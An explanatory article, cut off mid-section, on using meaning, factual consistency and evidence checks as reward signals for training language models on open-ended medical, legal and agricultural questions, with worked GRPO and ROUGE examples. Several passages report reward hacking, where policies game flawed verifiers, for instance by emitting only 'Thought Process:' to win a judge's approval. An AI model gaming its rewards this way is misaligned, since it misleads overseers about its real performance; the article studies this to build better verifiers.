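# Verifying Open-Ended Answers in Knowledge-Intensive Fields: Meaning, Factual Consistency and Evidence as Reward Signals

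## How checks on answers become rewards in training

A large language model is a program that writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, an automatic process scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

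The score therefore determines what the model learns. A short program can score the answer to a sum or a piece of code. No comparable software exists for an answer about a drug interaction, a tenancy dispute or a failing crop, so researchers have proposed several substitutes. Knowing how training uses scores helps in judging these substitutes, because a check that is good enough for marking an exam can fail badly once a model is trained to score well on it.

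The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule for producing answers. The *reward signal*, or reward, is the number that the training process assigns to an answer. A *verifier* decides whether an answer passes, and it may be a fixed program, a model or a person. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's output.

### From a score to a change in the model

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a training method that has since become popular, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It repeats a short cycle:

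1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question. Shao and colleagues used 64 per question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's *advantage*.
4. An update to the model raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A cap keeps any single update small.

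Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory.

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and the group has four answers. One verifier accepts an answer only if its text is exactly "408". Another accepts the number however the policy writes it.

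| Answer | Reward, exact match | Advantage | Reward, correct check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| four hundred and eight | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

With exact matching, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73. The answer written in words is also correct, but exact matching rejects it, so the update makes it less likely, just as it does the two wrong answers. The verifier's mistake therefore makes the measurement less accurate and also pushes the model in the wrong direction.

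If every reward in the table were ten times larger, the advantages would stay the same, because they depend only on how the answers' rewards compare with each other. If all four answers received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

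Repeated updates can move the policy far from the model it started as. To limit this drift, developers can subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree. If the policy is four times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, that answer enters the average as log 4, about 1.4. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where the developer chooses β.

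In practice this restraint has weakened, which makes training depend more on the verifier. Shao and colleagues set β at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001 and replaced the comparison model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the total drift could be large. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

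### Why mathematics and code came first

Before 2024, rewards usually came from a *reward model*, which learns from many human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced it with a function that extracts the final answer, compares it with the known one, and returns 10 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The name for this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from the same paper. Its training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check.

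*DeepSeek-R1* trained its first model, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. This training used no human demonstrations of reasoning and placed no constraints on the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

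The scale of that run explains much of the appeal of automatic checks. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A specialist who spent two minutes marking each answer would need nearly ninety working years. For mathematics and code, someone has already done the laborious work of writing an answer key or a set of test cases, so each further check takes almost no effort.

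Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made this observation into a general rule. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and he adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He spells out verifiability as five properties:

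- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond pass and fail.

"Law" is a strong word for this. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks on which the rule could have failed. The rule does convincingly explain why training took off where it did. Wei also acknowledges that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that a new diet is easy to propose but takes years to test.

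*DeepSeek-R1* reports the same limit. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models exploit them in large-scale training. It had no rules for checking answers to general requests, so it used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked the same exploitation. The paper also lists as a limitation that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

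### What a reward has to do

A reward must rank answers correctly and require little enough compute to score millions of them. It must also keep ranking answers correctly after the policy has adapted to it.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a verifier's ranking of answers matters in a setting where they could compute the true reward. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features that decided the outcome. Because the rules were fully known, a program could identify those features and serve as an exact verifier. The researchers trained a small model against deliberately flawed verifiers and scored it with the exact one. They summarized each flaw as a *selection error*, the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two answers.

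A verifier that checked only the word "allow" or "block" had a selection error of 0.504, so it was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones. Nearly every answer soon earned full marks, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. A verifier that could not distinguish between closely related features had a selection error of about 0.03 and did no visible harm. So a verifier can give the wrong absolute scores and still be useful if it ranks the better answer higher. The experiments used small models on one artificial task, and the amount of damage varied considerably between repeated runs, though the types of failure recurred.

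Adaptation by the policy is the hardest demand on a checker, because it makes the average error rate a poor guide to how training will turn out. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and distinguish random errors from those that a policy can learn to trigger. Policies can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards, though another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its accuracy on the arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

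This failure, called *reward hacking*, occurs when the policy raises its reward without improving the quality the reward was meant to measure, or while harming it. It requires no intention to cheat. If a kind of answer earns a high reward it doesn't deserve and the policy sometimes produces it, the cycle described above makes it more common. Policies can exploit LLM judges this way too. In one run that Gupta and Joshi discuss, 94% of a policy's outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

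This effect was observed before RLVR. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against learned reward models and scored them with a larger model that stood in for human judgement. The larger model's score rose at first, then fell as training continued, which they called *overoptimization*. In their runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Adding more human comparisons helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

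A rising reward curve does not reveal any of this. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of a policy's answers at the start and 10% of those are wrong, so that 45% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 70%, but half of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.70 while the share of correct answers has fallen to 35%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are not. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the training runs and their records are identical. To tell the two apart, a developer needs a judgement of correctness from outside the verifier, such as an audit of a sample of accepted answers.

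Such an audit is easy for a mathematics problem, but in medicine it requires a doctor or a stronger model that may itself be faulty. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of stronger reference models to audit training on medical and science questions. The reward from a weak LLM judge rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less.

### Questions that are open-ended and depend on knowledge

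A question is *open-ended* if many texts, differing in wording, length and content, would answer it well, so nobody can list all the acceptable answers in advance. It is *knowledge-intensive* if a correct answer depends on facts that the question does not contain, such as the findings of clinical trials or the current text of a statute. "What is the capital of France?" requires knowledge but has one short answer, while a request for a poem is open-ended but depends little on facts. Many of the questions people ask doctors, lawyers and agricultural advisers are both open-ended and knowledge-intensive.

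A parent asks a model whether a ten-month-old with a cough can have honey. The model answers that honey can carry spores that cause botulism in babies, so the parent should wait until after the child's first birthday. It cites a trial of honey for coughs in older children. A verifier could check this answer in four ways.

- **Does it mean the same as a known good answer?** If the reference answer reads "Honey is unsafe before twelve months of age", the advice matches, although the two texts share few words.
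- **Does it agree with a given source?** A clinic's leaflet might say "no honey under one year" and give no reason. The advice agrees with the leaflet. The statement about botulism has no support there, even though it is true.
- **Does the cited evidence support it?** The trial is about honey and coughs, but a result in older children gives no reason to think that babies are in danger.
- **Would an expert accept it?** A paediatrician might agree with every sentence and still mark the answer down, because it does not tell the parent which symptoms call for a doctor.

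Experts can write down such expectations in advance as a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output.

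## Why fixed rules fail on answers in medicine, law and agriculture

None of the four checks on the honey answer could run as a fixed program. Each needs a reader, either a person or a model, which makes it slower and more expensive than comparing an answer with a key. Developers therefore need a good reason to give up *rule-based checks*, meaning verifiers that are fixed programs, such as exact matching, keyword searches and test suites. The argument against using them in medicine, law and agriculture goes like this:

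1. A fixed program works on the form of an answer (its characters, words and numbers), not on its meaning.
2. Correct answers to an open-ended question have no bounded set of forms, so nobody can write them all into the program.
3. Whether an answer is correct often depends on facts outside it, such as the patient's history, the jurisdiction and date, or the soil and region.
4. Some errors and omissions do far more harm than others, and the harm has little to do with how many words they involve.
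5. So a fixed program will reject good answers, accept bad ones, or both.

Checkers for mathematics also check only form. This does little harm, because software can convert most final answers to a standard form and the correct answer does not vary by country. For code, a test suite runs the program, so two programs that look nothing alike both pass if they produce the right outputs, but a paragraph of advice to a farmer cannot be run.

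A rule that makes such mistakes could still serve as a reward if it ranked better answers above worse ones.

### Three answers about urea

Digital Green, a non-profit, runs an advisory chatbot for smallholder farmers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, a paper by its staff (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), includes a recommendation for rice that makes a good test case. Slightly reworded, it reads: "Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two equal doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting." Urea is a nitrogen fertiliser, and transplanting means moving seedlings from the nursery to the field.

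Rule-based comparisons of a longer answer with a reference usually count the words they share. In the ROUGE family of scores, ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The score is commonly calculated as twice the number of shared words or pairs divided by the total number in both texts. It runs from 0, for texts with none in common, to 1. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either.

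| Answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each hectare 60 kg of urea three weeks after transplanting, and the same again about three and a half weeks later. | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in one dose, 21 days after transplanting. | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Apply fertiliser appropriately. | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

The reference has 17 words. The answer in weeks has 22, of which seven match ("hectare", "kg", "of", "urea", "after", "transplanting" and one "and"), so its ROUGE-1 score is 14 / 39, or 0.36. The single-dose answer has 14 words, of which 12 match, so its score is 24 / 31, or 0.77.

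The answer in weeks is correct, since two doses of 60 kg make 120 kg, three weeks is 21 days, and another three and a half weeks leads to day 45 or 46. The single-dose answer contradicts the reference by putting the whole amount on at once, yet it gets more than twice the correct answer's score on all three measures. "Apply fertiliser appropriately", which Singh and colleagues use as an example of generic advice, scores lowest. It is useless, but arguably still better than the single-dose answer, because it does not mislead the farmer.

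If these three answers formed a GRPO group with ROUGE-1 as the reward, their advantages would be −0.19, +1.31 and −1.12. The update would make the correct answer less likely and the wrong one more likely. Negation causes an even worse error, because putting "Do not" in front of the reference reverses the advice but still scores 0.94.

A developer could try a stricter rule that accepts an answer only if it contains "120", "21" and "45". This rejects the single-dose answer but also the correct one. The developer could then allow "60 kg" and "three weeks" as alternatives, but the rule would still reject a correct answer written for a farmer who measures land in acres, where each dose is about 24 kg per acre. It would also accept "60 kg every three weeks", which is a different schedule.

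Word overlap with a reference answer appears to become less reliable as the reference gets longer. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) collected answers to medical exam questions from twelve language models and had an LLM judge accept or reject each one. They then measured how much of the reference's wording each answer contained, giving rare words more weight. The references averaged 3.4 words, about the length of a diagnosis, and a randomly chosen accepted answer had higher overlap than a randomly chosen rejected one 83.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In another task, the models had to reconstruct an exam question from its answer options. The references for that task averaged 82 words, and the figure dropped to 63.1%.

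These results correspond to selection errors, the measure used in the flawed-verifier experiments, of about 0.17 and 0.37. The comparison is rough because the results concern reconstructed questions rather than advice, and the reference judgments come from a model rather than a doctor. The pairs also mix different questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question.

Lawyers have reached a similar view of word overlap, though by judgement rather than measurement. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built *LEXam*, a benchmark drawn from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, with professors' reference answers averaging 248 words. They decided against ROUGE and similar scores because an answer can share much of the reference answer's wording and still reason wrongly, or share little of it and be right.

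### When the answer depends on facts it does not contain

Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to appeal against an eviction order, and the limit is thirty days in her state but ten in the next. "You have thirty days" is correct for her but could cause a tenant in the next state to miss the deadline. The wording is identical in both cases, so the text alone can't show whether the answer is correct. If the legislature later cuts her state's limit to fourteen days, a program that still uses the old reference will keep rewarding the old answer.

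A developer could store a reference answer for each jurisdiction and keep them all up to date. This would take a lot of work, but it could succeed as long as the tenant says where she lives. If she doesn't, the best reply may be to ask her, or to explain that the deadline varies and say where to find it, but neither reply would match a stored deadline.

In practice, questions often lack necessary context. *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from Ask Extension, an American service through which agricultural experts answer questions from the public. About a third of its roughly 12,100 single-turn test questions depended on a time, place or other circumstance that the question and photographs did not supply. The proportion is approximate because the researchers labelled only a first set by hand and left the rest to an automatic classifier. In a separate test on longer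 conversations, models had to decide whether to answer or ask for more information. The best model chose correctly only about 63% of the time.

Fixed matching still works for some tasks in *MIRAGE*. When the task is to name a plant, pest or disease, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expert's name for it, its scientific name or one of its common names. These names are few enough to list in full. For advice on what to do about the pest, Dongre and colleagues use a panel of LLM judges.

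Agricultural advice also varies between regions and goes out of date. Singh and colleagues report that recommendations for rice pests differ between Bihar in India and western Kenya because the two regions have different pests and regulations. They add that pesticide approvals and pest resistance can change within one to three years.

Whether advice is right also depends on the farmer's circumstances. The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative supported five AI advisory services in Kenya and Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 800 farmers, in which half of those who had not acted on the advice said they could not get or afford the inputs. A recommendation may match the agronomist's reference perfectly and still be wrong for a farmer who cannot buy the inputs.

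### What an omission costs

A man asks what to do about lower back pain that started yesterday. The reference answer has 100 words. The first 80 tell him to keep moving, take a painkiller if he needs one and expect to improve within a few weeks. The last 20 tell him to go to an emergency department if he has trouble urinating or goes numb around the groin. Those symptoms can mean something is pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine, and delaying treatment can cause permanent damage.

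An answer that copies the first 80 words but omits the warning has a ROUGE-1 score of 160 / 180, or 0.89. Every sentence in it is true and sounds responsible. An answer that keeps the warning but omits 20 words about staying active also scores 0.89. Word overlap gives both omissions the same penalty, although only omitting the warning could leave the man with permanent nerve damage.

Requiring the word "urine" would not solve this, because "there is no need to worry about passing urine" would satisfy the rule. A more basic problem is that someone with medical knowledge has to work out which omissions are dangerous for each question. Their written list is the start of a rubric, but a reader still has to check whether an answer gives the warning.

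Singh and colleagues similarly judge that, in farming, leaving out a safety precaution or a dose is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation, so they accept some loss of precision in their model. They did not measure the harm to farmers in either case.

### Overlap scores against agronomists' ratings

The AIEP study tested automatic scores against expert opinion directly. Collis and colleagues assembled 114 questions in English, some chosen by agronomists in Kenya and India and others drawn from 28,896 questions that users had put to the advisory services. The agronomists wrote a reference answer to each. Several language models then answered the same questions, and the researchers scored their answers in three ways:

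- with measures of shared words and phrases, including ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and Jaccard similarity;
- with embedding similarity, in which a model turns each text into a list of numbers and a program measures how closely the two lists align;
- with an LLM judge.

The agronomists separately rated the answers for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. The researchers treated these ratings as the truth and calculated how well each automatic score correlated with them. Several scores had statistically significant correlations with some ratings, but only the LLM judge reached even a low to medium correlation on more than one of the five criteria.

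This supports the case against word overlap, but any automatic score would have struggled on this test. The agronomists rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. When ratings barely vary, even a good measure will correlate weakly with them. The study therefore can't show how word overlap would perform on a mixture of good and dangerous answers, like the one in the urea example.

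The study by Collis and colleagues does not establish that an LLM judge would make a good reward either. The judge's ratings were generally close to the agronomists', though sometimes slightly lower, but a judge that is accurate on average can still rank individual answers wrongly. Collis and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge suits a broad assessment, and that finer distinctions between models will need more precise data and measures. Training requires even finer distinctions, because it compares answers from the same model.

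### Changing the question instead

If free text is too hard to check, a developer can instead ask for, for example, a choice between options or a form with separate fields. Benchmark designers have often done so. Only seven of the 162 legal tasks in *LegalBench* call for open-ended writing, and *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) notes that legal professionals had to grade those seven.

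Structured fields handle the urea example well. A form could ask for the total amount per hectare, the number of doses and the day of each dose. A program could then convert weeks to days, allow a two-day margin and compare the numbers. The answer in weeks would pass, the single-dose answer would fail, and "apply fertiliser appropriately" would leave every field blank. Experts also tend to agree on this kind of content. Among the reviewers who checked answers for Singh and colleagues, agreement on quantities such as doses was above 90%, while opinions varied more on matters of practice, such as organic or chemical treatment. Rule-based checks therefore work for doses, dates and similar items, provided that the question supplies the context.

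The drawback is that the form gives the model part of the answer. The model can infer from a field for the number of doses that one dose may not be enough. A field for emergency signs prompts it to list some, so the check can't show whether it would have mentioned them unprompted, which is where the back-pain answer failed. The developer could let the policy write freely and have a second model fill in the form from its answer, but then the verifier depends on that model's reading and is no longer a fixed rule.

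Multiple-choice questions are easier because the correct answer is among the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with them to 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two trained specially for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. The gap between each company's larger and smaller model also widened without the options, from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

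Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the 31-point fall. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of four options at random, a score of 82.3% means it knows about 76% of the answers, so guessing adds about 6 points. Faulty grading is also unlikely to explain much, since a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the LLM judge's verdicts agreed with 49.

But the fall probably overstates the gaps in the models' knowledge, because some exam questions make no sense without their options. One question in the set asks for "the true statement" about a type of milk tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, and a model can't tell which one the examiner had in mind.

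*LEXam* avoids this problem, because Fan and colleagues changed only the number of options. On 385 questions, a model had to decide which of five legal statements were correct, and each option was one combination of verdicts. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so the longest version listed every possibility. A model that knew which statements were correct would do equally well with four options or 32. But Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the seven models tested, fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 58.6% to 16.0% and went from third place to last, although the models around third place had very similar scores. With few options, a model can often use partial knowledge to rule out the wrong answers, which it can't do when a client asks an open question.

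Multiple-choice questions also rarely test whether a model can recognize that none of the options is right. When *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used questions with no correct option, where the model should have declined to choose, accuracy dropped substantially for nearly all the models tested.

Evidence from outside these fields is more favourable to multiple choice. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on one day's news questions. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% or 71% without them, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same. Inflated scores may therefore do no harm when the aim is to find the best model. Training, though, has to reward answering without options, because users do not supply them.

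It is less clear whether training on multiple choice damages free-form answers. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that two medical models trained on multiple choice, HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed, did worse on open-ended questions. A third, m1, was also trained on multiple-choice data but did not show the same drop. The three models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of multiple-choice training.

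Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried the conversion as a training method in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. They took about 20,000 examples from datasets in which one of two responses to a request is labeled as better. They showed the policy both responses in random order and rewarded it for picking the better one, which a simple program could check. Two models trained mainly this way beat versions trained with a learned reward model by averages of 2.6 and 3.29 points across seven benchmarks.

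Zhang and colleagues still used the learned reward model after the conversion. When they trained only on multiple choice, the models' responses became much shorter, so they added a small amount of training with the reward model. Their benchmarks cover general chat, creative writing and following instructions, not medical or legal knowledge. In medicine and law, the labels would matter more than the program that reads them. If the people or models that labelled the data preferred a fluent answer with the wrong dose, the check would reward the policy for choosing the wrong dose.

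## Judging whether an answer means the same as a reference answer

A person who knows that three weeks is 21 days can tell that the urea answer given in weeks matches its reference. A language model can often do this too, so some developers have replaced word counts with a model that judges whether the new answer means the same as the reference, and they use its judgment as the reward. This requires a definition of "the same", and the obvious definitions give wrong results on ordinary questions.

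### What counts as the same meaning

For training purposes, two answers to a question are *semantically equivalent* if they would lead a competent reader to the same beliefs about the matter and the same actions. Equivalence depends on the question as well as the two texts. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different answers if a problem asks for an exact value, but are both acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded π. Likewise, "6.79" matches "6.79 Nm" if the question asks for a torque in newton metres.

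An adult asks what to take for a tension headache, and the reference answer is "Paracetamol".

| Answer | Equivalent to the reference? | Would a doctor accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen | Yes | Yes |
| Anything except paracetamol | No | No |
| Paracetamol also brings down a fever | No | No |
| Paracetamol, but ask a doctor first if you have liver disease | No | Yes |
| Two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol, up to four times a day | No | Yes |
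| Ibuprofen | No | Yes |

Acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol, so those two answers are equivalent although they share no words. "Anything except paracetamol" contains the whole reference answer but reverses its meaning. The remark about fever is true and on topic, but it doesn't answer the question.

Mutual entailment, in which each statement must be true if the other is, comes closer to equivalence but is not the same as it. "Call a doctor if the baby's temperature reaches 38 °C" and the same advice with 311.15 kelvin entail each other, but a parent with an ordinary thermometer can act on only the Celsius version. The answers 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π don't entail each other because they are different numbers, but a builder would cut the same length of pipe using either.

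The table also shows that equivalence is stricter than correctness. The warning about liver disease improves the answer, but it breaks the equivalence because it would lead some readers to act differently. The answer with a dose tells the reader more than the reference does, and the answer "ibuprofen" names a different drug that also works.

A grader could relax the definition and accept any answer that includes everything in the reference and contradicts none of it. This would allow the added warning and dose, but not ibuprofen. It would also allow "Two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol every hour", a dangerous overdose, because the reference gives no dose to contradict. Comparing an answer with a reference can confirm only what the reference contains, so anything the answer adds needs a different check.

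### How a model verifier produces a reward

The most thorough test of this approach across many fields comes from Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. Their verifier scores an answer in four steps:

1. The training program collects the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, where the policy has to state its conclusion. The verifier does not see the reasoning above that line.
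2. A prompt asks the verifier whether the conclusion matches the reference. It tells the verifier to say no if the response is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.
3. The verifier assigns a probability to "yes" and to "no" as its next word.
4. For a *binary reward*, the program draws one verdict according to those probabilities and gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a *soft reward*, it divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

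If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the soft reward is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

Soft rewards can help when the verifier rejects every answer in a GRPO group, where binary rewards provide no learning signal. In a group of four, soft rewards of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.35 give advantages of about −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71, so the update favours the answer closest to being accepted. GRPO enlarges these small differences even when they are noise, so the method depends on the verifier's scores reflecting real differences between the rejected answers.

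Model verifiers agree with human labels far more often than fixed rules do. Zhao and colleagues compared published verifiers on four benchmarks of labelled answers. Exact matching was right 57.4% of the time on average, and Math-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical answers, was right 65.8% of the time. CompassVerifier, a 32-billion-parameter model built for this task, reached 89.4%. GPT-5.4-mini, a general model, reached 91.0% with an ordinary prompt. Zhao and colleagues raised this to 93.1% by using recurring mistakes to write better instructions and small programs that decide the clear cases first.

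They also examined 80 of the remaining disagreements by hand and traced 53 to doubtful labels or ambiguity. Many such disagreements may therefore have no agreed answer. The added rules cover numbers, units, formulas, choices and short phrases, so high accuracy here does not show that a verifier can compare two paragraphs of legal advice.

### Training against a verifier in 48 subjects

Su and colleagues started with ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 Chinese university exam questions written by experts. They removed the wrong options, leaving each question with a short reference answer, and used a model to translate the result into English. They released 570,000 of these examples. Among the test questions that a model could assign to a subject, basic medicine (9.9%) and law (9.2%) were the largest groups, while agronomy made up about 1%.

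To build the verifier, Su and colleagues trained a policy on 40,000 of the questions and kept all four of its answers to each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled each of these 160,000 answers as matching the reference or not. They then trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels, so nobody had to grade answers by hand. They excluded the 40,000 questions from later training.

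Next they trained new 7B policies, each on 30,000 questions, using three training methods. REINFORCE is an older method that weights each answer by its reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. The table shows the policies' percent accuracy on 6,000 test questions.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| 7B verifier, binary | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
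| 7B verifier, soft | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| 72B verifier, binary | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| 72B verifier, soft | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |

The policy scored 15.0% before training and 23.1% after ordinary training on the reference answers. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 22.6% without further training. Su and colleagues emphasise a gain of 7.0 points over exact matching when both runs use REINFORCE. The gain over the best exact-match run is 4.9 points. Soft rewards beat binary ones in every pairing, by 1.5 to 5.3 points.

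Training on more data widened the gap between the 7B verifier and exact matching. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy's accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching. Exact matching wrongly rejects many good answers, and this does more damage the longer the policy trains, which would explain the fall.

The verifier's special training also mattered. When an ordinary 7B model supplied the soft rewards, the policy reached only 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO. Su and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence, since small models can give "yes" a low probability even when the answer is correct. The same model did not cause this problem with GRPO, where the policy reached 27.1%. This may be because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

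In an earlier version of the same paper, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) also tried Jaccard similarity, which measures word overlap, as a reward. Training with it lowered the policy's score on school mathematics from 43.4% to 41.7%. With the same reference answers, rewarding responses that contained the reference raised the score to 57.2%.

### How far these results carry

Su and colleagues trained a new policy on each of two other collections with longer answers, one from web users and one written by language models. The verifier's advantage over exact matching held on both, ranging from 7.6 to 16.2 points. They also took policies trained on the exam questions with RLOO and tested them on eight outside benchmarks without further training. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the average was 50.6% with the verifier, 49.6% with exact matching and 38.9% for the untrained model. On the three general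 ones, the averages were 34.0%, 31.7% and 26.8%. Training with exact matching therefore produced most of the improvement that training with the verifier did.

The starting model also matters. DeepSeek-Math-7B, trained using RLOO, reached only 10.6% on the exam questions with soft rewards from the 7B verifier, compared with 9.8% with exact matching. On school mathematics, it scored lower with the verifier (40.6%) than with exact matching (49.3%).

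A more serious concern is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both graded the test answers and produced the labels used to train the 7B verifier. A policy that learned to give wrong answers that both models accept would earn undeserved credit in the test as well as in training. To address this, Su and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with people's on 500 answers. They agreed on 92.9% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

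Agreement between the grader and people was lowest in the applied sciences, which include medicine, pharmacy and agronomy. On 98 answers, the grader matched people 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The policy trained with REINFORCE and soft rewards gained 7.5 points over exact matching in that group. The 11% disagreement rate is worryingly large compared with that gain, although the sample is small and many grading errors would affect both policies alike.

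The references are also very short, averaging about four words. Su and colleagues say agreement on longer and more complex references remains an open question. On their school mathematics data, where references average 34 to 54 words, the verifier still beat exact matching, but soft rewards did no better than binary ones (62.9% against 63.0% with RLOO). Doubtful verdicts were also rare in a mathematics run they examined, with fewer than one reward in ten between 0.1 and 0.9.

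Removing the answer options made some of these questions unclear, as it did with the medical exam questions. One asks what an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments "belongs to", and the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". A teacher might reasonably answer "building confidence" and be marked wrong.

### Turning the reference into a list of checks

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RLVRR, a method that uses a language model only before training starts. The method turns each reference answer into checks that an ordinary program can run on answers several paragraphs long.

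A model first lists the key points that an answer must address. For each point, it picks one- or two-word keywords from the reference. Together, the keywords make up about 15% of the text. The model also writes three to six small programs that check features of style such as length, headings and lists, and gives each program a weight. During training, the reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

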